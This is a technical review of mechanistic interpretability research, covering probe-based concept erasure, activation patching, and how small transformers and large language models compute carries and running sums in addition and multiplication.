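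Testing on new swaps can also show whether a map has found a general variable. Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on sentences not used for training, but the same names appeared in both sets. When they used different names for the two sets, accuracy on the test set was low, which suggests that the maps had learned about particular names rather than a general variable for the order of the names.

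For the carry, a researcher could train the rotation without sums whose units digits are 7 and 8, the same sums held out for a probe, and then insert a carry of 0 into 57 + 48. If the rotation has isolated a carry that the network uses in every sum, the network should still answer 95.

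## Deleting a decoded value and checking what is lost

Researchers can replace the carry in 57 + 48 to test whether its value affects the answer, or delete it to test whether the network needs it. A network that adds by columns should start to get sums wrong if it loses its only record of the carry.

The simplest deletion takes the direction w of a linear probe, scaled to length 1, and removes the activation's component along it:

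h′ = h − (h·w) w.

After this projection, h′·w is 0 for every input, so the probe gives the same prediction for all of them. Researchers then run the remaining layers on h′ and measure the network's accuracy. They usually take a large drop as evidence that the network relies on the variable, and little or no drop as evidence that it doesn't.

The kind of mistake matters too. Suppose the network stores the units carry along w as 0 for no carry and 1 for a carry, and stores nothing else along that direction. Deletion then sets the carry to 0 for every sum, so the network should answer 95 to 57 + 48 but still answer 93 to 52 + 41. It would be right on the 55% of two-digit sums where the units don't carry. If it stored the carry as −1 or 1 instead, deletion would leave a 0, which stands for neither, and its answers would be hard to predict.

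### Erasing grammar from BERT

One projection is often not enough, because other directions may also predict the variable. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore introduced iterative nullspace projection. The nullspace of a probe is the set of vectors for which all its weighted sums are zero. The method has four steps:

1. Fit a linear probe for the variable.
2. Project the activations onto the probe's nullspace.
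3. Fit a new probe to the projected activations, and delete its directions as well.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always choosing the most common class.

The method was developed to remove information such as gender from word vectors. At first, a linear classifier could separate words associated with men from words associated with women with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, the linear classifier's accuracy was 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%.

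In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this kind of erasure to find out which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. They erased each property from the last layer and checked whether this did more damage than deleting the same number of random directions. The words were visible in the input, so BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any erasure.

| Property | Directions deleted, of 768 | Probe accuracy before (%) | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | Word accuracy after random deletion (%) |
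|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could decode phrase boundaries well, but erasing them from BERT's last layer did not hurt its predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use the boundaries in earlier layers. When BERT had to guess hidden words, erasing them hurt its predictions most around layers 5 to 7.

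"Amnesic Probing" also concluded that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the drop in word-prediction accuracy after deletion is about −0.09. But this measure ranks grammatical relations as the most important property, even though deleting 738 random directions did almost as much harm. If we subtract the harm done by random deletion, the correlation rises to about 0.6. Six properties are too few to establish a trend either way, but the phrase-boundary results show that a network can manage without a property at a layer where a probe decodes it well.

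A second control tested whether the erasure had removed too much. The researchers gave the network the true labels for the erased property and retrained the part of it that comes after the erasure. For coarse parts of speech, word accuracy rose to 97.3%, higher than before the erasure. The network could evidently make up for the damage once it had the labels, but the labels also gave it information that the original BERT lacked.

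With part-of-speech information deleted, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final" in the sentences the researchers inspected. A network might well make such mistakes if it had lost information about what kind of word was needed.

### Refitting the probe

Many researchers still delete only the direction that their probe found. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, fitted a new probe to the activations after such a deletion to check whether the variable was gone.

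The experiments used three tasks in which a network reads a sequence and gives an answer at every position:

- Parity: whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.
- Permutation composition: which of six possible orders three objects are in after a series of rearrangements.
- Bracket depth: how many brackets are open, up to ten.

Jiang trained five types of four-layer network on sequences of 40 symbols, with four runs of each type on each task. The types were a transformer and four recurrent designs (LSTM, GRU, Mamba and Mamba-2). Each network had activations of 128 numbers.

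The new probes worked about as well as the old ones. For bracket depth in the transformer's first layer, probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after the deletion. For parity in Mamba's last layer, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of the 60 trained networks, probe accuracy stayed within 0.02 of its original value. On parity and permutations, the deletions reduced the networks' own accuracy by at most 4.9%, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the networks did not use the variable.

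To illustrate the problem, Jiang uses an activation that stores a variable y twice, h = (y, y). If the probe reads only the first coordinate, deleting its direction leaves h′ = (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. The network's accuracy doesn't change if later layers use the second coordinate, but it collapses if they use the first, even though h′ still contains y.

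A small drop therefore doesn't show that the network can work without y. As Jiang argues, a large drop doesn't show that the network needs y either, but it can still be evidence of use. If deleting random directions causes a much smaller drop, later layers probably read the deleted copy, or something else stored along the same direction.

Exact copies are a special case. An ordinary probe, fitted with a penalty on large weights, would weight both coordinates equally, and deleting its direction would remove both copies. But some of the variable usually survives even when the network stores it only once. If h = g + c·v, where c is the variable, v its direction and g everything else, deleting w leaves

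c (v − (v·w) w),

which is zero only when w and v are parallel, and they generally aren't.

*What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (2024) describes an alternative called mean projection, which deletes the difference between the average activations of two classes. If g has the same average in both classes, this difference lies along v, so one deletion removes c. Iterative projection may delete more than necessary, and *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) gives an example with numerical variables where iterative projection doesn't find the best solution.

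### What full erasure costs

Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection, deleting up to 100 directions. To compare tasks with different numbers of classes, Jiang measured the relative loss,

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance),

which is 0 if the network loses nothing and 1 if it falls to guessing. Some of the average results were:

| Task and network | Loss after erasure | Loss after random deletion | New probe's accuracy | Chance |
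|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 0.95 | 0.00 | 66% | 50% |
| Parity, LSTM | 0.97 | 0.00 | 86% | 50% |
| Parity, Mamba | 0.46 | 0.00 | 51% | 50% |
| Permutations, transformer | 0.97 | 0.04 | 19% | 17% |
| Bracket depth, transformer | 0.93 | 0.59 | 31% | 9% |

Jiang concludes that the networks rely heavily on these representations. For parity and permutations this is not very surprising, because the erased variable is the answer, and in most cases Jiang erased it at the last layer. The output step takes weighted sums of that layer, so removing all the information about the answer that can be recovered with a weighted sum will almost certainly ruin the network's answers, whatever method it used to find them.

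Even a large loss of accuracy after erasure needs a refit check. The LSTM lost nearly all its accuracy on parity, yet a new probe could still read parity 86% of the time. The erasure had evidently disrupted the form in which the output step uses parity without removing all the information about it.

Bracket depth in the transformer is a better test, because Jiang erased it after the first layer, and the three layers that followed could have made up for the damage. Deleting 100 of 128 directions does great damage even when the directions are random, but when only 32 were deleted, the relative loss was 0.83 for the probes' directions and 0.04 for random ones. The later layers did not make up for the damage.

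Jiang repeated the test on two pretrained language models after training them further on the same tasks. On parity, erasure lowered relative accuracy by 0.71 in the transformer Pythia-160M and by 0.89 in Mamba-130M, while erasing matched random subspaces lowered it by less than 0.03. A loss of 0.71 would take a network that starts at 98% accuracy down to about 64%. Deleting only the probe's direction had lowered relative accuracy by at most 0.036 in Pythia and by 0.0002 at Mamba's last layer. Mamba's activations varied no more between inputs along the deleted direction than along a random one, so removing it hardly changed them.

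Most of these erasures were partial. Across the pretrained models and tasks, decoding fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs before Jiang stopped at 256 directions. Jiang therefore treats the measured losses as a lower bound on the loss from complete erasure. The losses also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia.

Even complete erasure removes only what a linear probe can read. In one of the small Mamba networks, after 23 directions were deleted, a new probe decoded parity with only 51.4% accuracy, but the network's own accuracy did not fall. The network presumably kept parity in a nonlinear form that its other parts could still use. Jiang notes that after a variable is hidden from one kind of nonlinear probe, another kind might still decode it, so no known procedure removes every encoding.

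Erasing the carry would instead remove too much. Either units digit alone predicts the carry better than chance, so complete linear erasure would also have to remove information about the sizes of both digits. A network that never computed a carry and used only heuristics about the sizes of numbers would then make mistakes too. A useful check is whether the network still gets the last digit of the answer right, since that digit depends on the units digits but not on the carry out of them.

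### Sudoku and mazes

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) used single-direction deletion on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network that solves puzzles without writing out its working. The model has 27 million parameters and two internal states, one high-level and one low-level, each with 512 numbers per position. It updates the low-level state more often and refines its answer over up to 16 steps. The researchers studied published versions trained on difficult Sudoku puzzles and on 30-by-30 mazes.

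At the last step, linear probes on the high-level state predicted with about 88% accuracy whether a Sudoku digit broke the rule for its row, column or box, and with 95.7% accuracy whether the model had found a valid route through a maze. Rodrigues and Kang then projected out the probes' directions, which had an effect near zero, as did deleting random directions. But setting the whole high-level state to zero at every step lowered the share of correct Sudoku cells by 19.3 percentage points and the share of valid maze routes by 32.5.

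Rodrigues and Kang also removed features found by a sparse autoencoder. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.63 points, compared with 3.40 for 50 random features. In mazes, accuracy fell by 2.99 and 3.35 points respectively. They conclude that the model spreads its computation across the state, and that the probes' directions have no special causal role.

The experiment shows that deleting those particular directions does little harm, but the model may still use the variables. Rodrigues and Kang don't report refitting a probe or erasing directions iteratively, so the variables may have remained readable after each deletion. Their results make this likely. Sudoku probes fitted with different random seeds had directions with an average cosine similarity of about 0.71, so deleting one such direction would leave about 70% of the length of another. Some of the disagreement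 between probes may be noise in the fitting, but it is poor evidence that each variable lies along a single direction.

Some of the variables may not have been very decodable to begin with. One probe predicted whether each Sudoku cell was correct, with 82.5% accuracy on the high-level state. The model gets about 82% of cells right, so always answering "correct" would do almost as well. The 95.7% accuracy on mazes is also much less impressive given that the model finds a valid route through about 92% of them. Deleting a direction that improves so little on guessing would probably have little effect.

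To show convincingly that the model doesn't use a decoded variable, the researchers would need to choose variables that a probe decodes well above these baselines. They would then need to erase each one until new probes failed, including nonlinear ones, and find that the model still solved its puzzles. On mazes, nonlinear probes of the low-level state were up to 17.4 points more accurate than linear ones, so linear erasure alone would probably leave some of the information behind.

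### Redundancy and self-repair

A network can use a variable without needing any one copy of it. Suppose that y is 0 or 1, that h = (y, y), and that the next layer outputs 1 when the two coordinates of h add up to more than 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If y is 1, deleting either copy lowers the sum from 2 to 1, and if y is 0, the sum stays at 0, so the output is the same in both cases as before the deletion. Only deleting both copies shows that the output depends on y.

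Whole components can be redundant in the same way. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Two attention heads each brought in information about the first relation, here "mentor". Disabling one did not fully break the reasoning, so the researchers had to disable both together.

Later layers can also restore a value that the researcher has deleted. If the digits of 57 and 48 are still in the residual stream, a later MLP could compute the carry again. Elazar and colleagues saw something like this in BERT. After they erased coarse parts of speech from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered to within about 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. The erasure removed only linearly decodable information, so the later layers may have made surviving information linearly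 decodable again rather than recomputing it.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model seems to recover in a similar way. In Rodrigues and Kang's Sudoku results, setting the low-level state to zero at any one of the reported steps lowered accuracy by at most 1 point, but doing so at every step lowered it by 19.3 points. The model receives the puzzle again at each update, so it can rebuild much of the lost information. A researcher who deleted the state only once might therefore underestimate its importance.

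Replacing a state can reveal a dependence that deleting it misses. On mazes, zeroing the low-level state at a single step never reduced the share of valid routes by more than 4.5 percentage points. Replacing it with the state from a different maze, at the fourth step or any later one, reduced the share by 43 to 56 points. The model could apparently recover from missing information about the route much more easily than from wrong information.

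Even when deletion causes a loss, the network may not be following the procedure. Du and colleagues gave their transformers wrong answers to about 5% of the training questions, and the networks memorised these answers. The researchers then erased the intermediate person, such as Adam's mentor, until linear probes could identify that person less than 10% of the time. The networks became worse at answering new questions and, to a lesser extent, at repeating the memorised wrong answers. Following the two relations would never produce those wrong answers, so the networks must have used the intermediate person partly as a cue for recalling them.

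## Carries and running sums in small networks trained on arithmetic

Small networks trained only on arithmetic are good subjects for these tests. Researchers choose every training example, so the networks can't have learned a variable from other text. The networks also have few enough parts that researchers can replace or delete each one. For addition, these experiments give good evidence that some networks compute carries and use them. The evidence for running sums in multiplication relies more on probes.

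### Three-digit addition

In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) trained six small transformers to add numbers of up to three digits whose sums were below 1,000. Each had two layers and produced all three digits of the answer at once, at three equals signs after the question. All six learned to add without error.

According to Kruthoff, the first layer combines the digits of each column and separates columns that sum to 10 or more from the rest. In the second layer, attention brings in information from the column to the right, which determines whether a carry arrives. The last MLP then adds the carried 1.

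Plots of the activations showed groups that fit this description, but groups alone are weak evidence, because a carry is only a threshold on a weighted sum of the digits. Deleting components gave better evidence. When Kruthoff set the last MLP's output to zero, the networks still got 90% to 96% of the digits right in sums without carries. In sums like 057 + 048, where the units carry and the tens digits add up to 9, they never got the tens digit right and got the hundreds digit right only 12% of the time. The wrong digits were one too low, so the typical answer to this sum would be 095, which is what column addition gives without the carries. In one network, deleting about 86 of the MLP's 128 units removed all carrying without harming sums that had no carries.

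Deleting one attention head in the second layer had almost the opposite effect. Digits that needed a carry stayed correct, but in sums without carries, only 31% of tens digits were right and the others were one too high. The head apparently supplies the information that no carry is due, and without it the last MLP often adds a 1 anyway. These results varied a lot between the six networks.

One-layer networks never learned to add perfectly. Their activations separated columns by whether the digits in that column added up to 10 or more, but not by whether a carry arrived from the right. The incoming carry was easy to see only in the activations of networks that added correctly, so its appearance there is not just a by-product of receiving the digits as input.

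Kruthoff's networks did not learn a method for numbers of any length. Similar networks trained on three-digit sums got only 10% to 15% of six-digit sums right. Adding 100 six-digit sums to the training set made them almost perfect, and Kruthoff found the same carrying components in a network trained this way. The operations seem to transfer to new columns fairly easily once the network has seen a few examples that use those columns.

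### Carrying through a run of nines

Addition is harder for a network that writes the answer from the left, because the first digit can depend on the last column. In 555 + 448 = 1003, the units column produces a carry, which passes through two columns that each add up to 9. With 444 in place of 448, nothing carries and the answer is 999.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 small transformers to add, subtract or do both. Most had two or three layers, and the numbers had 5 to 15 digits. Long runs of carries would otherwise be rare, so the researchers made them more common in the training data. Of the 46 networks, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions. The longest numbers these networks handled had 13 digits, and the 15-digit network made exactly ten mistakes. Five-digit addition alone has 10 billion possible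 questions, and each training step used new ones, so a lookup table can't explain the results.

From these networks, the researchers derived a method that works from left to right. It first classifies each column by its own digits:

- 1 if they add up to 10 or more, so the column certainly carries.
- 0 if they add up to 8 or less, so it certainly doesn't.
- U, for uncertain, if they add up to 9, because the column then carries only if it receives a carry.

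The units column can't receive a carry, so a 9 there counts as 0. To resolve an uncertain column, the method looks to its right:

combine(x, y) = y if x is U, and x otherwise.

For 555 + 448, the values from hundreds to units are U, U and 1. Combining the first two gives U, and combining that with 1 gives 1, so the hundreds column carries.

| Column | Sum of its digits | Carry from its own digits | Resolved carry | Digit of the answer |
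|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 13 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Tens | 9 | U | 1 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 9 | U | 1 | 0 |
| Thousands | none | none | none | 1 |

The resolved carry is the value of the first column, reading left to right, that is certain, so the network can start combining columns before it has read the units.

An earlier one-layer network without this step answered 0901 to 555 + 446, when the correct answer is 1001. The tens digits add up to 9, so the carry from the units makes 10, which should put a 0 in the tens and carry 1 into the hundreds. The network wrote the 0 but missed the second carry, as one would predict if it carried only when a column's own two digits added up to 10 or more.

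Quirke and colleagues searched their networks automatically for components that could perform each part of the method, then deleted those components to see which answers went wrong. They found every part in all 27 accurate networks that could add. But a search for the parts of one method might miss a different method, so their interventions on four of the networks are more convincing.

Path patching is a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. Suppose the original sum is 555 + 448 and the donor is 555 + 444. A researcher replaces only the carry information that reaches the MLP producing the hundreds digit, using the donor's activations. If that path holds the resolved carry, the hundreds digit should change from 0 to 9 and the other digits should stay the same, giving 1903. As a control, using 555 + 447 as the donor should change nothing, because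 its units also carry.

Quirke and colleagues found that changing only the deciding carry changed exactly the digit that depended on it, and that control swaps had no such effect. When they moved the carry signal gradually from one value to the other, the output switched abruptly, as expected if the signal represents a carry of 0 or 1.

No single component was necessary for the carry. In a network that could also subtract, swapping a group of attention heads that delivered a borrow changed the answer digit every time, but swapping any one of them had almost no effect. Deleting heads one at a time had missed this group.

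The researchers also tested whether the components they had found were enough on their own. In a five-digit network, they kept 48 of the 152 components and replaced the outputs of the rest with their averages. The network retained 94% of its accuracy, compared with none when they kept 48 random components. When they used outputs from other sums instead of averages, the network retained 62%, so the map of components was useful but probably incomplete.

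These interventions show that the networks use a resolved carry, but they are weaker evidence that the networks resolve it by the method in the table. The main evidence for the three-way classification is a set of plots in which columns marked 0, 1 and U form separate clusters, while patching revealed a two-way signal for whether a column carries by itself. The method also resolves every carry by the time the network reaches the equals sign, but linear probes detected the resolved carry only later, when the network was about to write the digit that depends on it. Quirke and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that any single head selects the column that decides the carry.

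Another possibility is that the networks compute a carry as a linear probe can, by comparing a weighted sum of the digits with a threshold. That might explain why probes separated carries less clearly in networks for 10 to 13 digits, where the rightmost columns would have tiny weights. But a single weighted sum is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The networks can solve 555,555,555 + 444,444,448, whose total is only four parts in a billion larger than that of 555,555,555 + 444,444,444. The 32-bit numbers that such networks typically use have about seven significant digits, too few to distinguish these totals in one calculation.

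Quirke and colleagues do not claim that large language models add in this way. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports that swapping a learned carry subspace in one such model gave no clear support for a carry mechanism.

### Running sums in multiplication

Carries in multiplication can be much larger than 1. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, as a₀, a₁ and so on, and b₀, b₁ and so on. Column k then collects all the products whose positions add up to k:

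s_k = Σ a_i · b_j, summing over all pairs with i + j = k.

The running sum also includes the carry from the column to the right,

r_k = s_k + ⌊r_(k−1) / 10⌋,

and the digit to write is r_k mod 10. For 57 × 48, this gives:

| Column k | s_k | Incoming carry | r_k | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 × 8 = 56 | 0 | 56 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 68 | 5 | 73 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 × 4 = 20 | 7 | 27 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

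The answer is 2736.

Bai and colleagues trained two networks, each with two layers and four attention heads per layer, to multiply four-digit numbers. The first network's training examples initially included written working between the question and the answer. The researchers removed eight tokens of the working after each pass through the data, until only the question and answer remained. This network got every test product right without writing any working. The second network was trained only on questions and answers and got about 1% of the products right, although about 81% of its individual digits were correct. A 12-layer network trained the same way as the second did no better.

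Linear probes decoded the running sums much better from the successful network than from the unsuccessful one, although both had the same architecture and received the same digits. This is good evidence that receiving the digits is not enough for a network to make the sums easy to decode.

The written working is also unlikely to explain the result. For 8331 × 5015, the working multiplies 8331 by one digit of 5015 at a time and adds up the results, starting with 41,655 + 83,310 = 124,965. The running sums for the first four columns are 5, 16, 19 and 49, which are not steps in that working. The network seems to have learned to arrange the calculation differently from the working it was trained on.

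A linear probe given only the digits can only approximate these running sums, just as it can only approximate single products. If all digits are equally common, the best weighted sum of the digits accounts for about 85% of the variation in r₃ for two four-digit numbers, but its typical error is still about 17. A probe that is usually within one or two of the true value must therefore be using products that the network has already computed, so the size of the error is more informative than a correlation.

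Bai and colleagues also examined where the successful network moved information. In the first layer, attention heads paired digits from the two factors, with different pairs held at different positions. In the second layer, the position about to write an answer digit attended to the positions holding the pairs required for that digit. To write the 3 in 2736, for example, such a network would retrieve the pairs (7, 4) and (5, 8) for column 1 and (7, 8) for the carry. The researchers describe this as a tree that stores partial products and later retrieves them.

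An attention head can only add weighted vectors, so it first stores a combination that identifies the two digits. A later MLP has to multiply them. An attention pattern shows which digits reach a position, but not whether the network has multiplied them yet.

The tree also differs from long multiplication as people do it. Information can move between positions only once per layer, so a two-layer network can't pass a carry along eight columns one at a time. It could instead calculate each running sum directly from all the products that contribute to it:

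r_k = ⌊Σ a_i · b_j · 10^(i+j−k)⌋, summing over all pairs with i + j ≤ k.

For column 1 of 57 × 48, this is 68 + 5.6 = 73.6, which rounds down to 73, the same value as in the table. A probe for the running sum can't distinguish these two calculations.

The comparison is also limited because the second network usually fails, so it doesn't show what a probe would find in a network that multiplies correctly by some other method. The claim that the successful network uses the running sum rests on probes and attention patterns, and no test replaced the running sum to see whether the answer changed. Darade and Thorat showed that such evidence can mislead. In their networks, intermediate values could be decoded at a position that did not supply them to the output.

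### Teaching the running sum directly

Bai and colleagues then taught the running sum to a network with no written working in its training data. They attached a linear probe to each of two attention heads in the second layer and trained the probes and the network together. The quantity to minimise was

loss = answer loss + λ × average of (z_k − r_k)²,

where z_k is a probe's estimate of the running sum r_k, the average covers both probes and all eight columns, and λ sets how much these errors count. Unlike an ordinary probe's errors, these also adjusted the network's weights.

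With this addition, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy on four-digit multiplication, compared with about 1% without it. The ordinary network had learned only the first two digits and the last one, counting from the right. The new network also learned the middle digits, and its attention formed a similar tree. It also had an attention head that attended to all the necessary digits at once, so it may have learned a somewhat different mechanism.

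The experiment is strong evidence that learning the running sum helps a network learn multiplication. Being able to decode the running sum afterwards with a probe is no evidence, because the researchers trained the network to make it decodable. The gain in accuracy also doesn't prove that the final network calculates its answer from the running sum. The network must bring the right digits together at the right position to predict r_k, and it could then use those digits in another way. A useful control would be to teach the network a different sum of the same number of digit products, one that multiplication doesn't need. If that helped much less, the gain would more likely come from the running sum itself.

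The successful and unsuccessful two-layer networks had the same architecture but were trained differently. The University of Chicago's article about the research, *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication*, nevertheless says that ordinarily trained networks lack an architecture for storing and retrieving intermediate information.

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, also disputes the idea that multiplication is hard because digits depend on distant columns. Wei arranges the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid, where each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 weights applies the same rule to every cell repeatedly until the answer appears. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits, it was correct on every test, including on numbers of 4,096 binary digits.

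This network certainly works step by step, and its intermediate values can be read without a probe because they are the numbers in the grid. But Wei supplied the products in the input and trained the network on the correct result of each step, so we can't tell from this experiment what a network would learn from answers alone. Five other designs, including transformers, learned to predict single steps perfectly from the same grids, but all of them failed when Wei ran them repeatedly on longer numbers. A network can therefore compute each intermediate value correctly when given the previous one and still be unable to carry out the procedure.

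### Swapping a carry in multiplication

Networks can learn to multiply without written working and without being taught a running sum. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer transformers on a million products of numbers with up to four digits. Three networks trained with a space between the digits got 89%, 80% and 78% of products right. A network trained without spaces got 1%, but the researchers tried this format only once.

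A transformer predicts each digit at the position of the token before it. Without spaces between answer digits, the same position has to represent one digit and predict the next. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that a space helps because its position only has to predict the next digit. In the best network, the activations at these spaces formed rings, and after the fourth layer the angle around the ring followed the incoming carry.

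To test whether the network used this information, the researchers paired products that nearly always had the same column sum s_k but had different incoming carries. They copied the activation at the space before one digit from the run on one product (the donor) into the run on the other. When a donor carry of 5 replaced a carry of 10 at the thousands digit, the answer followed the donor's carry in 46% of cases if the activation was copied after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. Copying activations at other positions from the third layer onwards had almost no effect. The researchers did not count copying after the sixth layer as evidence, because the activation there determines the digit whatever method the network used.

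For the ten-thousands digit, swapping the activation at the space just before it did nothing until after the fifth layer, and then worked only 15% of the time. Swapping the activation one space earlier, before the digit to its left, worked 36% to 39% of the time in the third and fourth layers. The network writes from left to right, so it reaches that space first, and calculating the digit there already requires the same carry. Testing only the space before the ten-thousands digit would have missed most of this effect.

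The swaps are better evidence than Bai and colleagues' probes that the network uses what the activation holds, but they don't show what that is, because the original and the donor have the same column sum. Suppose that sum is 48. With a carry of 10, the original has a running sum of 58 and a digit of 8. With a carry of 5, the donor has a running sum of 53 and a digit of 3. After the swap, the network should write 3 whether the activation holds the carry, the running sum or the digit. The digit is less likely, at least after the fourth layer, because the activations there are arranged around the ring in order of the carry.

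Satariyan and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish the carry from the running sum, and propose using donors with different column sums. For example, if the donor's column sum were 41 and its carry 5, its running sum would be 46. If the activation held only the carry, the network should add 5 to the recipient's column sum of 48, get 53, and write 3. If the activation held the running sum, the network should write 6.

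## Addition in large language models

Small networks trained only on arithmetic can learn to compute carries and use them. A general language model learns addition from ordinary text and may add quite differently. Researchers have mostly studied short sums that the model must answer without writing out intermediate steps.

A lookup table of memorized answers is unlikely to explain much of a language model's addition beyond two-digit sums. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports a search for test sums in about 2.6 million public records used in the later training of Olmo-3, an open language model. The search found 76 of 98 two-digit sums, but only one of 98 four-digit sums (9999 + 1) and no six-digit ones. The final model got 73% of six-digit sums right, counting answers with and without written working. The search didn't cover the model's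 earlier training text, but there are about 800 billion pairs of six-digit numbers, so no text could contain more than a tiny share of them.

### Partial rules in Llama3-8B

To test whether language models add with heuristics, Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching to find the attention heads and MLPs that matter most in Llama3-8B. They then replaced the outputs of all the other heads and MLPs with averages. The correct answer scored 0.96 on a scale from 0 (everything averaged) to 1 (the intact model).

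The researchers next tested single MLP units in the upper half of the network. About 200 units per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for the model to answer correctly. Each unit n has an activation hₙ, which depends on the input, and a fixed vector vₙ, which the MLP adds to the residual stream in proportion to hₙ. If uₜ is the vector that the output step uses to score the answer t, then, leaving out rescaling, the units together add

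Σ hₙ (vₙ · uₜ)

to that answer's score. A unit works as a partial rule if hₙ is large for inputs with a certain pattern and vₙ · uₜ is large for the answers that fit it.

For 226 − 68, the unit for answers between 150 and 180 responds, and so does another for answers ending in 8. These two rules leave 158, 168 and 178. Suppose that a third, made-up rule favours answers from 130 to 165, and that each rule adds one point to every answer it fits:

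| Answer | From 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | From 130 to 165 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 159 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

No single rule identifies 158, but 158 gets the highest total. Other units respond to only one of the two numbers. One responds to numbers that leave a remainder from 5 to 25 when divided by 50, so it is active for 68, which leaves 18. Units like this often seem to pass information to later layers instead of favouring particular answers.

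Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important units to at least one rule. A unit matched a rule if the inputs that most strongly activated it overlapped enough with the inputs the rule covers. They then set all the units for one rule to zero and tested sums that the model normally gets right. For addition, average accuracy fell to 56% on sums that the rule covered and to 86% on sums that it didn't. The units therefore matter more where their rules apply, but the drop on other sums suggests that the rules describe the units only roughly.

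For each sum, the researchers also removed units whose rules applied to it. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such units per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. The units still in use at the end of training already accounted for most of the model's performance at earlier stages, so the heuristics do not seem to have replaced some other method.

Nikankin and colleagues reject the idea that the model memorises whole sums, because each unit responds to a pattern that many sums share. They also reject the idea that it uses a robust algorithm, because it makes mistakes and its units seem to contribute independently, in no particular order. When the model got a sum wrong, the relevant units added slightly less to the score of the correct answer than when it got one right, but there were no fewer of them.

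The evidence against memorised sums is stronger than the evidence against a procedure. A procedure that runs on imprecise values also makes mistakes. Column addition needs the last digit of each column's sum, and a unit that responds to answers ending in 8 could be providing it. The classification shows which sums activate a unit, but not how the network determines that their answers end in 8.

### The same units in words and code

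In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether three Llama models use the same units for a calculation regardless of whether it is written in symbols, as a word problem or as Python code. The question matters because accuracy depends on the format. For products below 1,000, Llama3-8B was right 97% of the time in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in word problems.

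The researchers ranked the units for each format and kept those that ranked highly in all three. For addition and subtraction in Llama3-8B, the correct answer kept almost its full score when they averaged out all MLP units in the upper half of the network except 100 to 500 shared units per layer. They left attention and the lower layers intact.

They then took calculations that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared units' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of the same number of random units corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model uses the same units across formats, and that it fails because those units have the wrong activations.

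The result is good evidence that the units favour answers in the same way in every format, but weaker evidence about how the model finds them. Both runs contained the same numbers, so the copied activations already favoured the correct answer, whatever computation had produced them.

The shared units also don't always match the same rules in every format. For addition, 54% matched exactly the same set of rule types in all three. Most of the matches concerned the answer rather than the numbers being added. There were 808 matches for digit patterns in the answer, 596 for its remainders and 387 for its range, compared with 222 for digit patterns in one of the numbers being added. (A unit could match several types.) The units that match rules about the answer therefore either respond after the network has combined the two numbers or combine them themselves.

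### Adding angles

A unit can't detect that a sum ends in 8 from the rough sizes of the two numbers, because a weighted sum of sizes rises or falls steadily while the last digit repeats every ten. The network must therefore encode something about each number that also repeats.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, cite a proposal by Kantamneni and Tegmark, also from 2025, that would provide this. Language models, on this account, represent numbers on a generalised helix and add them with a "Clock" method. A helix combines a coordinate that grows with the number and an angle that repeats. If the angle repeats every T, the number a has the angle

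θ_a = 360° × a / T.

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, like adding hours on a clock. With T = 10, the number 57 has the same angle as 7 (252°), and 48 has the same angle as 8 (288°). These add up to 540°, or 180° after a full turn, which is the angle for 5, so the answer ends in 5.

To do this with coordinates, the network can use

cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b,

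with a similar formula for the sine. An MLP would have to supply the products, at least approximately.

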